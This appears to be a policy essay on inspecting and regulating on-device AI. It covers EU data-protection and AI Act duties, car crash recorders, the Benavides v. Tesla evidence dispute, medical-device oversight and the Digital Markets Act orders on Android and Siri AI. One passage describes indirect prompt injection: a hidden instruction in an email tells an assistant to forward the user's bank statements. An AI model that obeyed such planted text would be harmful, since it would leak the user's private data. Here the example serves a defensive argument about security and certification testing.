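The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies to on-device AI. Its principle of data minimisation, which DP-3T's designers cited, allows an organisation to use only the personal data necessary for its purpose. Data protection by design requires building that limit into the product, including its default settings. A provider that uploaded every photograph and answer in case one later proved useful would struggle to justify this under either rule.

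An older law, the ePrivacy Directive, generally requires a company to get the user's consent before storing information on a phone or reading information already there, whether or not the information is personal. The company doesn't need consent for transmitting a communication or for what is strictly necessary to provide a service the user has requested. A developer can easily defend a history of results that the user can open as part of the service, but it is harder to defend uploading that history to improve the developer's statistics.

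The AI Act, as amended in July 2026, leaves the GDPR and the ePrivacy Directive in place, apart from two narrow provisions on processing personal data. The GDPR lets an organisation process data when a legal obligation makes this necessary, so a provider could rely on the monitoring duty for data it can show it needs. Health data requires a further justification, such as explicit consent or a law on the safety of medical devices. The ePrivacy Directive has no general exception for a company's legal duties, so a provider that must collect relevant data "systematically" under the AI Act may still need each user's permission to get it from their phone.

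Aggregation solves only part of this problem. Totals that cannot identify anyone fall outside the GDPR, which is a strong reason to use the private counting methods that Apple and Google developed. But each phone still has to send something, and the European Data Protection Board, which represents the EU's privacy regulators, considers that the ePrivacy rule can cover information that software computes on a phone and then sends out. A European provider should therefore expect to ask for consent even for a noisy, encrypted count, and it will then face the same opt-in bias as Washington State's evaluators.

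Consent works better when the user has a reason to give it. Someone whose app has just made a serious mistake may be willing to send the developer that one result. Asking at that point yields less data than continuous telemetry, but the data is more relevant, and the user knows what they are sharing.

To check whether a system treats ethnic groups differently, a company may need data on ethnicity, which the GDPR protects especially strictly. Article 4a, added by the 2026 amendment, lets a company use such data to find and correct bias, but only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. The company must secure the data, keep it from other parties, record why it was necessary, and delete it once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. The ban on outside access makes it hard to give the data to an independent auditor, who would have to collect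 separate data or test the system on the company's premises.

### A recorder in the car

A device can also keep its own record, which people open only after something goes wrong. Most new cars already have an event data recorder, which continuously overwrites a few seconds of information on speed, braking and seat belts, and saves it when the car detects a crash.

In the United States, a carmaker that installs a recorder must make a tool for reading it commercially available, so an insurer or an injured person's expert can extract the data without the carmaker's help. Under the Driver Privacy Act of 2015, the data belongs to the car's owner or lessee, and others need consent or a court order to access it, with a few exceptions such as federal safety investigations. The EU requires recorders in new cars but bars them from storing anything that identifies the individual car or its owner. National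 authorities there may use the data only for accident research and analysis.

These recorders show how the car moved but little about why its driving software made a decision. International rules for automated lane keeping require a second recorder, which logs when the system was on, when it prompted the driver to take over and which software version was running. Neither recorder has to keep the camera images the software used to identify what was ahead.

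In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration also requires reports. In June 2021 it ordered companies to report certain crashes in which automated driving or an advanced driver-assistance system was on within 30 seconds before the crash. The 2025 version of the order gave companies five days to report the most serious crashes. The order covers crashes that a company has notice of, so a carmaker whose cars transmit crash data over the mobile network will learn of more crashes than one that waits for customers to complain. A higher number of reports may therefore reflect better telemetry rather than worse software. The agency warns against using raw totals to compare companies.

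In August 2025 the agency opened an inquiry into Tesla because the company had reported some crashes months late. Tesla attributed the delays to a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed. The agency could question the delays because it had the crash dates, but it would have had much more trouble finding crashes that no one had reported.

### Benavides v. Tesla

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a case in the federal court in Miami, Tesla had the fullest record of a fatal crash and was the only party that could easily read it. In April 2019 a Tesla Model S with its Autopilot driver assistance on ran through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, and struck a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside the parked vehicle. The driver, George McGee, had been reaching for a dropped phone.

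The plaintiffs wanted the detailed data from the Autopilot computer, which could show what the car had detected before the impact. Tesla said it did not have the data. The plaintiffs then hired a specialist to decode a chip from the wrecked car, and he found the data there. The Washington Post reported that Tesla later acknowledged in court that the data had been on its servers all along. The car had sent it there soon after the crash. The plaintiffs accused Tesla of withholding evidence. Tesla's lawyers said the company had made a mistake and had not hidden anything.

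In August 2025 the jury found Tesla one-third responsible and ordered it to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal. The verdict concerned the car's design and Tesla's warnings, so it did not settle whether the company had withheld the data on purpose.

A court could order Tesla to produce the data, but the order was of little use while Tesla maintained that there was none. The plaintiffs overcame this because they had the physical computer and found someone who could read it. If the only copy had been on Tesla's servers, they would have had no evidence to contradict the company, and if it had been only in the car, the crash might have destroyed it. Two copies, one of them in a format that independent experts can read, would protect against errors by the maker and damage to the device.

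| Record | Who holds it | Who can read it | Who can compel disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash recorder in an American car | The car's owner | Anyone with the commercial tool and permission | A court; federal safety investigators |
| Autopilot data in the Benavides case | Tesla, with a copy recoverable from the car | Tesla; a specialist, with difficulty | A court, in the lawsuit; the federal regulator |
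| High-risk AI log on a company's laptops | The company using the system | That company, if the developer documented the format | AI Act authorities; a court |
| AI log on a consumer's phone | The consumer | Perhaps only the developer's app | A court or the police; under the AI Act, an authority can demand logs from the provider only if the provider controls them |

### Could a phone keep a similar record?

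A local record for an AI app could contain the date, a hash of the model, the settings, the result and the model's confidence. The user could choose whether to keep the input too. If the app signed each entry, an expert could later detect changes to it. The developer would publish the format, and the user could export the record for a doctor, a lawyer or a regulator. This record would preserve far more about a single case than the minimal event record Chung and Badhe proposed for organisations, and the app would send nothing out until the user decided to.

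But an app that gives wrong medical advice can't detect the harm the way a car detects a crash, so it can't save only the important seconds. It has to record every use and keep the entries until any harm would normally have come to light, which takes years for some illnesses. The AI Act's six-month minimum may be too short, even where it applies.

A long record is also sensitive. An abusive partner could read it, and the police could seize it with the phone. Encryption and a simple way to delete entries would reduce the danger from a partner. Deletion would also let a user who had misused the model destroy the evidence, so a local record is much better suited to investigating failures than misuse. A compulsory record would be too intrusive for a general assistant, which people ask about all kinds of things. The case for requiring one is stronger for an app with a narrow medical purpose, whose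 users may want a history of their results anyway.

### Medical devices

Medical regulators have long dealt with products whose faults appear only after sale. Under EU law, software that informs a diagnosis generally needs approval from an independent body. Its maker must then monitor its performance, report serious incidents and look for trends in less serious ones. The maker has 15 days to report most serious incidents and 10 to report a death, which is similar to the AI Act's deadlines. Harm can be indirect, as when a wrong result leads a patient to delay treatment.

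The AI Act lets makers avoid duplicate work by combining its monitoring plan with the one that device law already requires. Once the Act applies to them, makers report incidents involving medical devices to the device regulator, and the Act requires a further report only for breaches of fundamental rights, such as unlawful discrimination. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that the European Commission's draft guidance takes the same approach for other sectors with equivalent rules. This division may not last, because the Commission sought to simplify the device rules and change the AI Act's list of product laws in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025).

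In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve some updates in advance. A maker can submit a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device, describing the intended changes, how it will test each one, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can release updates that stay within it without applying again. For example, a plan might allow retraining on new photographs, provided that accuracy does not fall below a fixed level for any group of patients. The regulator can then control a changing model by checking test results, without any data from users' phones.

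The FDA can also order studies after approval. In January 2024 it authorised DermaSensor, a handheld device that helps family doctors decide whether to refer a patient with a suspicious skin lesion. Melanoma is rarer in some groups, so the original trials included few cases from them. The FDA therefore required the company to test the device further on patients who represented the American population, including those groups.

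### An app that misreads skin lesions

Suppose a company launches a phone app in Europe in January 2027. The user photographs a mole, and a model on the phone either rates it low-risk or advises a visit to a doctor. No photograph leaves the phone. The app detects 90% of melanomas on light skin but only 60% on dark skin, because its training data contained few examples of melanomas on dark skin.

In the first year, users photograph 2,000 moles that are in fact melanomas, 1,960 on light skin and 40 on dark skin. The app detects 1,764 of those on light skin (90%) and 24 of those on dark skin (60%). Its overall detection rate is 89.4%, so someone who saw only that figure would probably miss the problem on dark skin. Telemetry from the phones would not provide even the overall rate, because a phone can report that it called a mole low-risk, but the biopsy result that proves it wrong is in a hospital's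 records.

Ana, who has dark skin, uses the app in March 2027, and it tells her that a mole is low-risk. In January 2028 a doctor diagnoses melanoma. If she or the doctor complains, the company must assess whether the delay seriously harmed her health and, if it did, report the case to the device regulator within 15 days. If neither complains, the company may never learn of the case. Doctors who see such patients are therefore a better source of reports than the phones are.

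When the company investigates, a local history would show which model Ana used and what score it gave. If she had also kept the photograph, engineers could run it through their archived copy of that model. If entries were deleted after six months, the evidence would have disappeared in September, four months before her diagnosis. The AI Act would not have helped her either way, because its logging rules for medical devices take effect in August 2028.

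Ana's case alone doesn't show that the app is worse for people with dark skin. To find out from its users, the company would need their skin tone, results and later diagnoses, all sensitive data, and consent to collect them from the phones. Article 4a would also require it to show that less intrusive data would not be enough, and here such data probably would be. The company could ask skin clinics for 40 photographs of confirmed melanomas on dark skin from patients who had agreed to their use in research. If the app detected 90% of such cases, the chance that it would find 24 or fewer of the 40 would be less than one in a million, so even this small audit could reveal a fault that telemetry from every user would miss.

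If the difference amounts to unlawful discrimination, it could also lead to a report under the AI Act once the Act applies. The authority that received the report would have to inform the national bodies that protect fundamental rights. Those bodies could ask for the company's documents, which would be far more useful if they included accuracy figures for each skin tone.

The company's obvious remedy is to retrain the model. Under European device law a significant change may need fresh approval, whereas in the United States a plan could have authorised the retraining in advance. The AI Act also discourages retraining. The company can keep selling the app after August 2028 without meeting the Act's high-risk requirements if it leaves the design unchanged, but it must meet all of them if it retrains the model after that date and regulators treat this as a significant change. The Commission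 could remove much of this disincentive by stating in guidance that a correction for one group of patients, tested under an agreed plan, does not end the exemption.

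## Who decides what outsiders may inspect in on-device AI?

The company behind a skin-lesion app can archive its old models, publish its accuracy figures and write logs that other people can read. But it can't make the phone prove which model ran or stop an operating system update from changing how the app behaves. Apple and Google control both, just as they controlled what contact-tracing apps could do with Bluetooth in 2020. The EU has since passed a law that can overrule them, but the law is meant to help their competitors and helps inspectors only as a side effect.

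### What a platform owner controls

| What the platform owner decides | Current example | What outsiders can't do without its agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Which assistants get deep access to the system | On Android, Gemini can operate other apps in the background | A rival can't offer an assistant that does the same |
| What the programming interfaces offer | Apps can question Apple's general on-device model, but not the version that summarises notifications | A researcher can't put test questions directly to that version |
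| What the device reports | Apple chooses which prompt fragments its phones are polled about | A regulator can't get a count of failures that no report covers |
| What the hardware will attest to | An iPhone checks the software on Apple's AI servers, but offers no similar proof about its own model | A court can't get proof from the phone of which model gave an answer |
| When models change | Apple stops approving old versions of iOS after it replaces them | A researcher can't reinstall an old model to repeat a test |
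| What apps may do | An ordinary iPhone app can't read other apps' notifications | A newsroom can't automatically collect false headlines from volunteers' phones |

Microsoft has similar power over the AI features it supplies. Paint on a Copilot+ PC, for example, generates a picture only after Microsoft's server has checked the prompt. But the owner of a Windows PC can install other software without asking Microsoft, run any open-weight model and record everything it does. An iPhone owner can run an open-weight model too, but only inside an app that Apple has checked and that has limited access to the rest of the phone.

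### What the Digital Markets Act requires

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) is an EU competition law for "gatekeepers", very large companies that other businesses depend on to reach customers. Under Article 6(7), a gatekeeper must give other companies free and effective access to the operating system features that its own products use. The European Commission's *EU Citizens Q&A* lists iOS, Android and Windows among the systems covered. Fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide turnover, or 20% for repeated breaches.

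In *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe*, Scott Morton (2026) argues that the article matters for AI because opening the phone now is much easier than breaking up a monopoly in AI assistants later. Most people carry one phone, so an assistant that works badly on it can't compete for the phone's owner. European and American authorities spent more than a decade trying to undo Google's dominance in search, with little success.

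The Commission can issue a "specification decision" that spells out how a gatekeeper must comply. It issued the first two in March 2025, both to Apple. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, one covers nine features that connect iPhones with other companies' devices, such as showing notifications on a smartwatch. The other covers how Apple handles developers' requests for access.

On 8 July 2026 the EU's General Court upheld Apple's status as a gatekeeper for iOS and the App Store. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, the judges also ruled Apple's challenge to the interoperability duty inadmissible, so they did not decide whether the duty is lawful. Apple could still appeal, and FSFE's *Legal Corner* (2026) noted later that month that Apple's second case, against the specification decision, was still open.

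### The decision on Android

On 16 July 2026 the Commission told Google how to open Android to rival AI services. Suppose Ben prefers another company's assistant to Gemini. While driving, he asks it to find his flight number and send it to Ana. The assistant needs four things from the phone.

The assistant first has to hear him. A low-power chip listens for "Hey Google" even when the screen is off, but Google has kept other companies' wake words off that chip. The assistant then has to find the flight number. Many apps store data in AppSearch, a central index on the phone, but only the default assistant can search it, and a phone can have only one default.

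Next, the assistant has to send the message. It can use an action the app offers, such as "send a message", or operate the app as a person would, in a separate virtual window. Google has reserved both methods for its own services. Finally, the assistant needs processor time and permission to work in the background, and it may also use a model on the phone.

The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* sets out 11 features that Google must open, free of charge and with Ben's consent. Rivals must get the same performance from Gemini Nano, Google's on-device model, as Google's own services do. They must also be able to install their own models and run them under the same conditions. When Google adds something new to one of the 11 features, rivals must get it at the same time as Google's services.

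Google has until 1 August 2027 to do most of this, and until August 2028 to let several assistants listen for their wake words at once. The April draft had set a deadline of January 2027 for many of the features. Specification proceedings can't lead to fines, as the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) explains, so the Commission would have to open a separate investigation to punish Google for ignoring the decision. That threat is credible, because a week after the decision the Commission fined Google €890 million for two other breaches of the DMA, according to the European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026).

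Google appealed to the General Court in September. Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data* reports that Google argues the order would weaken privacy safeguards and create security risks. Google also argues that Android is already open to other services, according to Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026). The decision stays in force during the appeal unless the court suspends it.

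### Google as the examiner of its rivals

For five of the 11 features, including app data, ready-made actions and control of other apps, Google may admit only assistants that meet standards of privacy, security and integrity. It must publish draft terms by 1 February 2027 and final ones by 1 May, and rule on each application within four weeks. The Commission says that Google and independent third parties will certify assistants.

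Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal commentary, questions how independent the certifying bodies will be. Google approves them, can revoke a certificate, and appoints the body that hears appeals. Google can also temporarily suspend a rival if it has "a consistent body of evidence" that the rival may seriously harm users, but the decision sets no standard for how strong that evidence must be. One condition for certification is that an assistant be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", which two honest examiners could easily interpret differently.

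In its 2025 decision on Apple, the Commission had insisted that a gatekeeper could not choose who benefits from the rules, and had rejected distrust of outsiders as a justification because nobody can verify it. Wolters Kluwer suggests that the Commission probably sees an AI assistant that acts on its own as riskier than a smartwatch. That view would be reasonable and would justify an examination, but it doesn't explain why the company that owns the main competing product should conduct it.

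Google's compliance will also be harder for outsiders to check under the final decision than it would have been under the draft. The draft would have required Google to supply public versions of all its progress reports. The decision requires one only for the final report on each feature, unless the Commission asks for others. In several places the draft also required a particular programming interface, where the decision often describes only the result Google must achieve. Anyone can call an interface and check its behavior against its documentation, but finding out whether a rival's assistant works as well as Gemini takes far more testing, and the Commission will have to do much of it.

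### The dispute over Siri AI

Apple announced a new assistant, Siri AI, on 8 June 2026 and said that iPhone and iPad owners in the EU would not get it with that year's software. Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) blamed the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) for the delay. EU users could still get Siri AI on Macs, whose operating system the European Commission has not designated under the DMA.

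According to Quartz (2026), Apple had proposed a layer between rival assistants and the phone, called the Trusted System Agent, which it wanted to introduce over 18 months. If Ben asked a rival assistant to send Ana his flight number, the assistant would pass the request to Apple's software instead of searching his email itself. Apple's software would then find the number and send the message.

The Commission rejected the plan. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that Apple had only asked for an 18-month exemption, during which no other assistant would have had an equal chance on the iPhone. ABC News' *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026) reports that he compared this to asking a police officer for an exemption from a speed limit. Five weeks later, the Commission gave Google more than a year to open Android, during which Gemini keeps its advantage.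 Apple could fairly ask why the Commission accepted that delay but not the one Apple requested.

Outsiders can't judge whether Apple's proposal was good enough. The competition department refused a request for the Commission's correspondence and minutes on the Trusted System Agent, as the request page *DMA compliance assessment of Apple's "Siri AI"* shows. By contrast, the Commission published its draft measures for Android and invited comments before it decided.

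By late October Apple was calling the talks constructive. Siri AI was still missing from European iPhones in November. The German site mobiFlip guessed in *Apple und Siri AI in der EU* (2026) that it would arrive in spring 2027. The site also suspected that the law was partly an excuse, because Siri AI was unfinished and didn't yet support many languages.

### Does forced access endanger privacy?

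Apple (2026), a response to the Android draft, gives the fullest statement of the companies' case. Apple had no direct stake in that decision but feared the Commission would apply the same measures to iPhones.

Its central argument concerns indirect prompt injection, which tricks an assistant through instructions planted in content it reads. Suppose someone sends Ben an email with hidden text telling any AI assistant that reads it to forward his bank statements. An assistant that can only chat does little harm if it obeys, but one that can search all of Ben's apps and send messages can do a lot. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because the assistant has legitimate access to the readable data.

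Apple adds that Ben can't protect himself by reading consent screens, since he can't foresee how several permissions will interact. Apple considers the operating system the only layer that can enforce limits on every app. It also objects that Google would have to open its on-device models to everyone, with no clear way to exclude a developer who used them to make sexual images of real people.

The Commission responds that privacy and cybersecurity law still apply, that users choose which assistants get access, and that Google may screen applicants for the riskiest features. Several of these safeguards are stronger in the final decision than in the draft that Apple criticised. Certification and the power to suspend an assistant address much of the complaint that Google could not keep bad actors out, at least for the five restricted features. Gemini Nano is not one of those features, so Apple's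 objection about on-device models has more force.

Scott Morton is suspicious of safeguards that a platform owner designs. Companies have used warnings and extra permissions before to defeat users' choices, so the draft required consent for rivals to look the same as consent for Gemini.

Prompt injection also threatens Gemini and Siri AI. It is a reason to limit what any assistant can do, but it favours the platform owner's assistant only if that assistant resists such attacks better, and Apple's response does not compare them. Apple's better argument is that each additional assistant with deep access gives attackers another company's mistakes to exploit, and some of those companies will be small. The Trusted System Agent would reduce that risk, but Apple would see how people use its competitors' products and decide what those products could do.

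EPICENTER's *The DMA Compliance Trap* (2026), a critical think-tank briefing, proposes a compromise. Any app would get ordinary access, but deep access would require certification under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products. This public standard would replace Google's criteria. The timing is a problem because the law's main duties do not apply until December 2027, four months after Google's deadline.

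### Access for rivals and access for inspectors

None of this gives a researcher a right to inspect Gemini Nano. Article 6(7) benefits companies that provide services or hardware. A university that only wants to find faults could perhaps publish a small testing app and claim access as a provider, but it would struggle to get its app certified as an assistant.

If rivals can install their own models on equal terms, some will probably choose open-weight models, which anyone, including researchers, can download and test. A user who distrusts Google's model could then switch to one that outsiders have examined. But opening the phone to rivals also makes it harder to control monitoring of users, because each new assistant a user allows can read their messages and may send them to its own servers.

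Researchers are fairly well placed to look for security faults. Apple publishes the software of its AI servers, pays people who report serious flaws, and lends specially configured iPhones to researchers it selects. Owners of Google's Pixel phones can unlock them and install a modified version of Android, although some apps then won't run because the phone no longer passes Google's integrity check. These arrangements are much less useful for studying wrong medical answers or biased summaries, because that work requires many outputs from a known version of the model, and the phone maker can change the model at any time.

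The law has a similar gap. American copyright law bans breaking the digital locks on software, with a temporary exemption for good-faith security research. In 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend an exemption for people who test generative AI for bias and other harmful output. The Justice Department adopted a policy in 2022 of not prosecuting good-faith security researchers under the main computer crime law, but companies can still sue them or close their accounts.

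In the EU, a lawful user may observe and test how a program works, and a licence can't remove that right. Taking the code apart is legal only for narrower purposes, such as making another product work with it. The Digital Services Act gives approved researchers access to data from very large online platforms. These include the App Store and Google Play, but not iOS, Android or the models inside them.

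### How far does the contact-tracing comparison hold?

The same two companies control the same layer of the phone, and they again cite privacy as their reason for refusing access. The technical answer is also similar. In 2020 they built an operating system function that matched Bluetooth codes for an app without giving the app the list. The Trusted System Agent would likewise carry out a rival's request without giving the rival the underlying data. Both designs protect users and keep the platform owner in control of what the function can do.

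Apple and Google are also working together again. Siri AI uses technology from Google's Gemini, so the assistants on nearly all European phones may soon depend on one supplier's models. Scott Morton wants the Commission to investigate that partnership separately.

Governments' demands, however, have changed since 2020, when they wanted to run their own service on every phone and some wanted it to collect data about people's contacts. An inspector who wants an audit rather than telemetry can use invented inputs, so companies can't cite users' privacy to keep an auditor from testing the notification model in the way they did when they refused a central contact-tracing server. They would have to cite trade secrets or the risk that testers would teach attackers how to break the model.

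The legal position has changed even more. Veale complained that governments in 2020 lamented their loss of sovereignty without trying to legislate. The EU has now legislated, and Google is under a binding order with a deadline. But the procedure began on 27 January 2026, and most Android users will wait until the summer of 2027 for the result, about 18 months later. By comparison, Britain held out against Apple for eight weeks. A health authority facing a new epidemic could not use Article 6(7) to get a function in time, and the article would not oblige Apple to build a function that its own products don't use.

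The Commission also can't make Apple launch Siri AI in Europe, though it can forbid Apple to favour its own assistant. In 2020 a government that rejected the companies' terms got an app that barely worked on iPhones. In 2026 Europeans got no Siri AI on iPhones, although they could use other assistants in their more limited form. Losing a convenient product for some months is much less harmful than losing a public health tool, so the Commission can wait longer than Germany could.

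The dispute also weakens the companies' old argument that a single interface had to suit every government, good or bad. Apple now sells iPhones whose features differ between Europe and America, and Google may have to open Android in Europe but not elsewhere. A function for accountable governments therefore need not exist on every phone in the world. However, an authoritarian government can still cite Europe as a precedent and demand its own version.

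Personal computers fit the comparison least well, because neither Apple nor Microsoft stands between an inspector and an open-weight model on a laptop.

### Making the choices more accountable

The easiest improvement is to publish the criteria for access. In April 2021 outsiders could not tell which rule the NHS app's update had broken. Google's certification terms should avoid that problem if they specify tests an assistant must pass instead of qualities it must have. For example, a term could require that an assistant obey no more than a stated share of the malicious instructions hidden in a published set of emails. Gemini should have to take the same test, with its score published beside its rivals' scores.

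Someone other than the platform owner should judge the results. Apple and Google accepted outside operators for their contact-tracing analytics. Certification also needs independence, with an examiner and an appeals body that Google can't appoint or dismiss. A national cybersecurity agency could accredit them, and applicants could pay the fees. The cost would be hardest on small developers, so the rules would need a cheaper route for them.

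Open standards, such as a common format for app logs or the shared protocol for private counting, help when many parties have to read or check the same records. But companies do not have to adopt them, and the counting protocol is still a draft.

Of these measures, only legal duties work against a company that refuses to cooperate. A law on inspection could require much less than the DMA requires of Google. It could require platform owners to let accredited testers query every model that ships on a phone, including the one that summarises notifications. It could also require them to keep old versions available for testing and provide a way to verify which model a phone is running. None of this requires users' data, and testing could take place on the company's premises if it was worried about its secrets.

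Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let the Commission evaluate general-purpose models itself or appoint independent experts to do it. The Commission can demand access to a model through programming interfaces or to its source code. It may use this power to check whether a provider is complying with the Act when documents don't settle the matter, or to investigate the most serious risks. A small phone model that misreports the news may not be a priority for the Commission, and a university or newspaper that wants to investigate it has no equivalent right.
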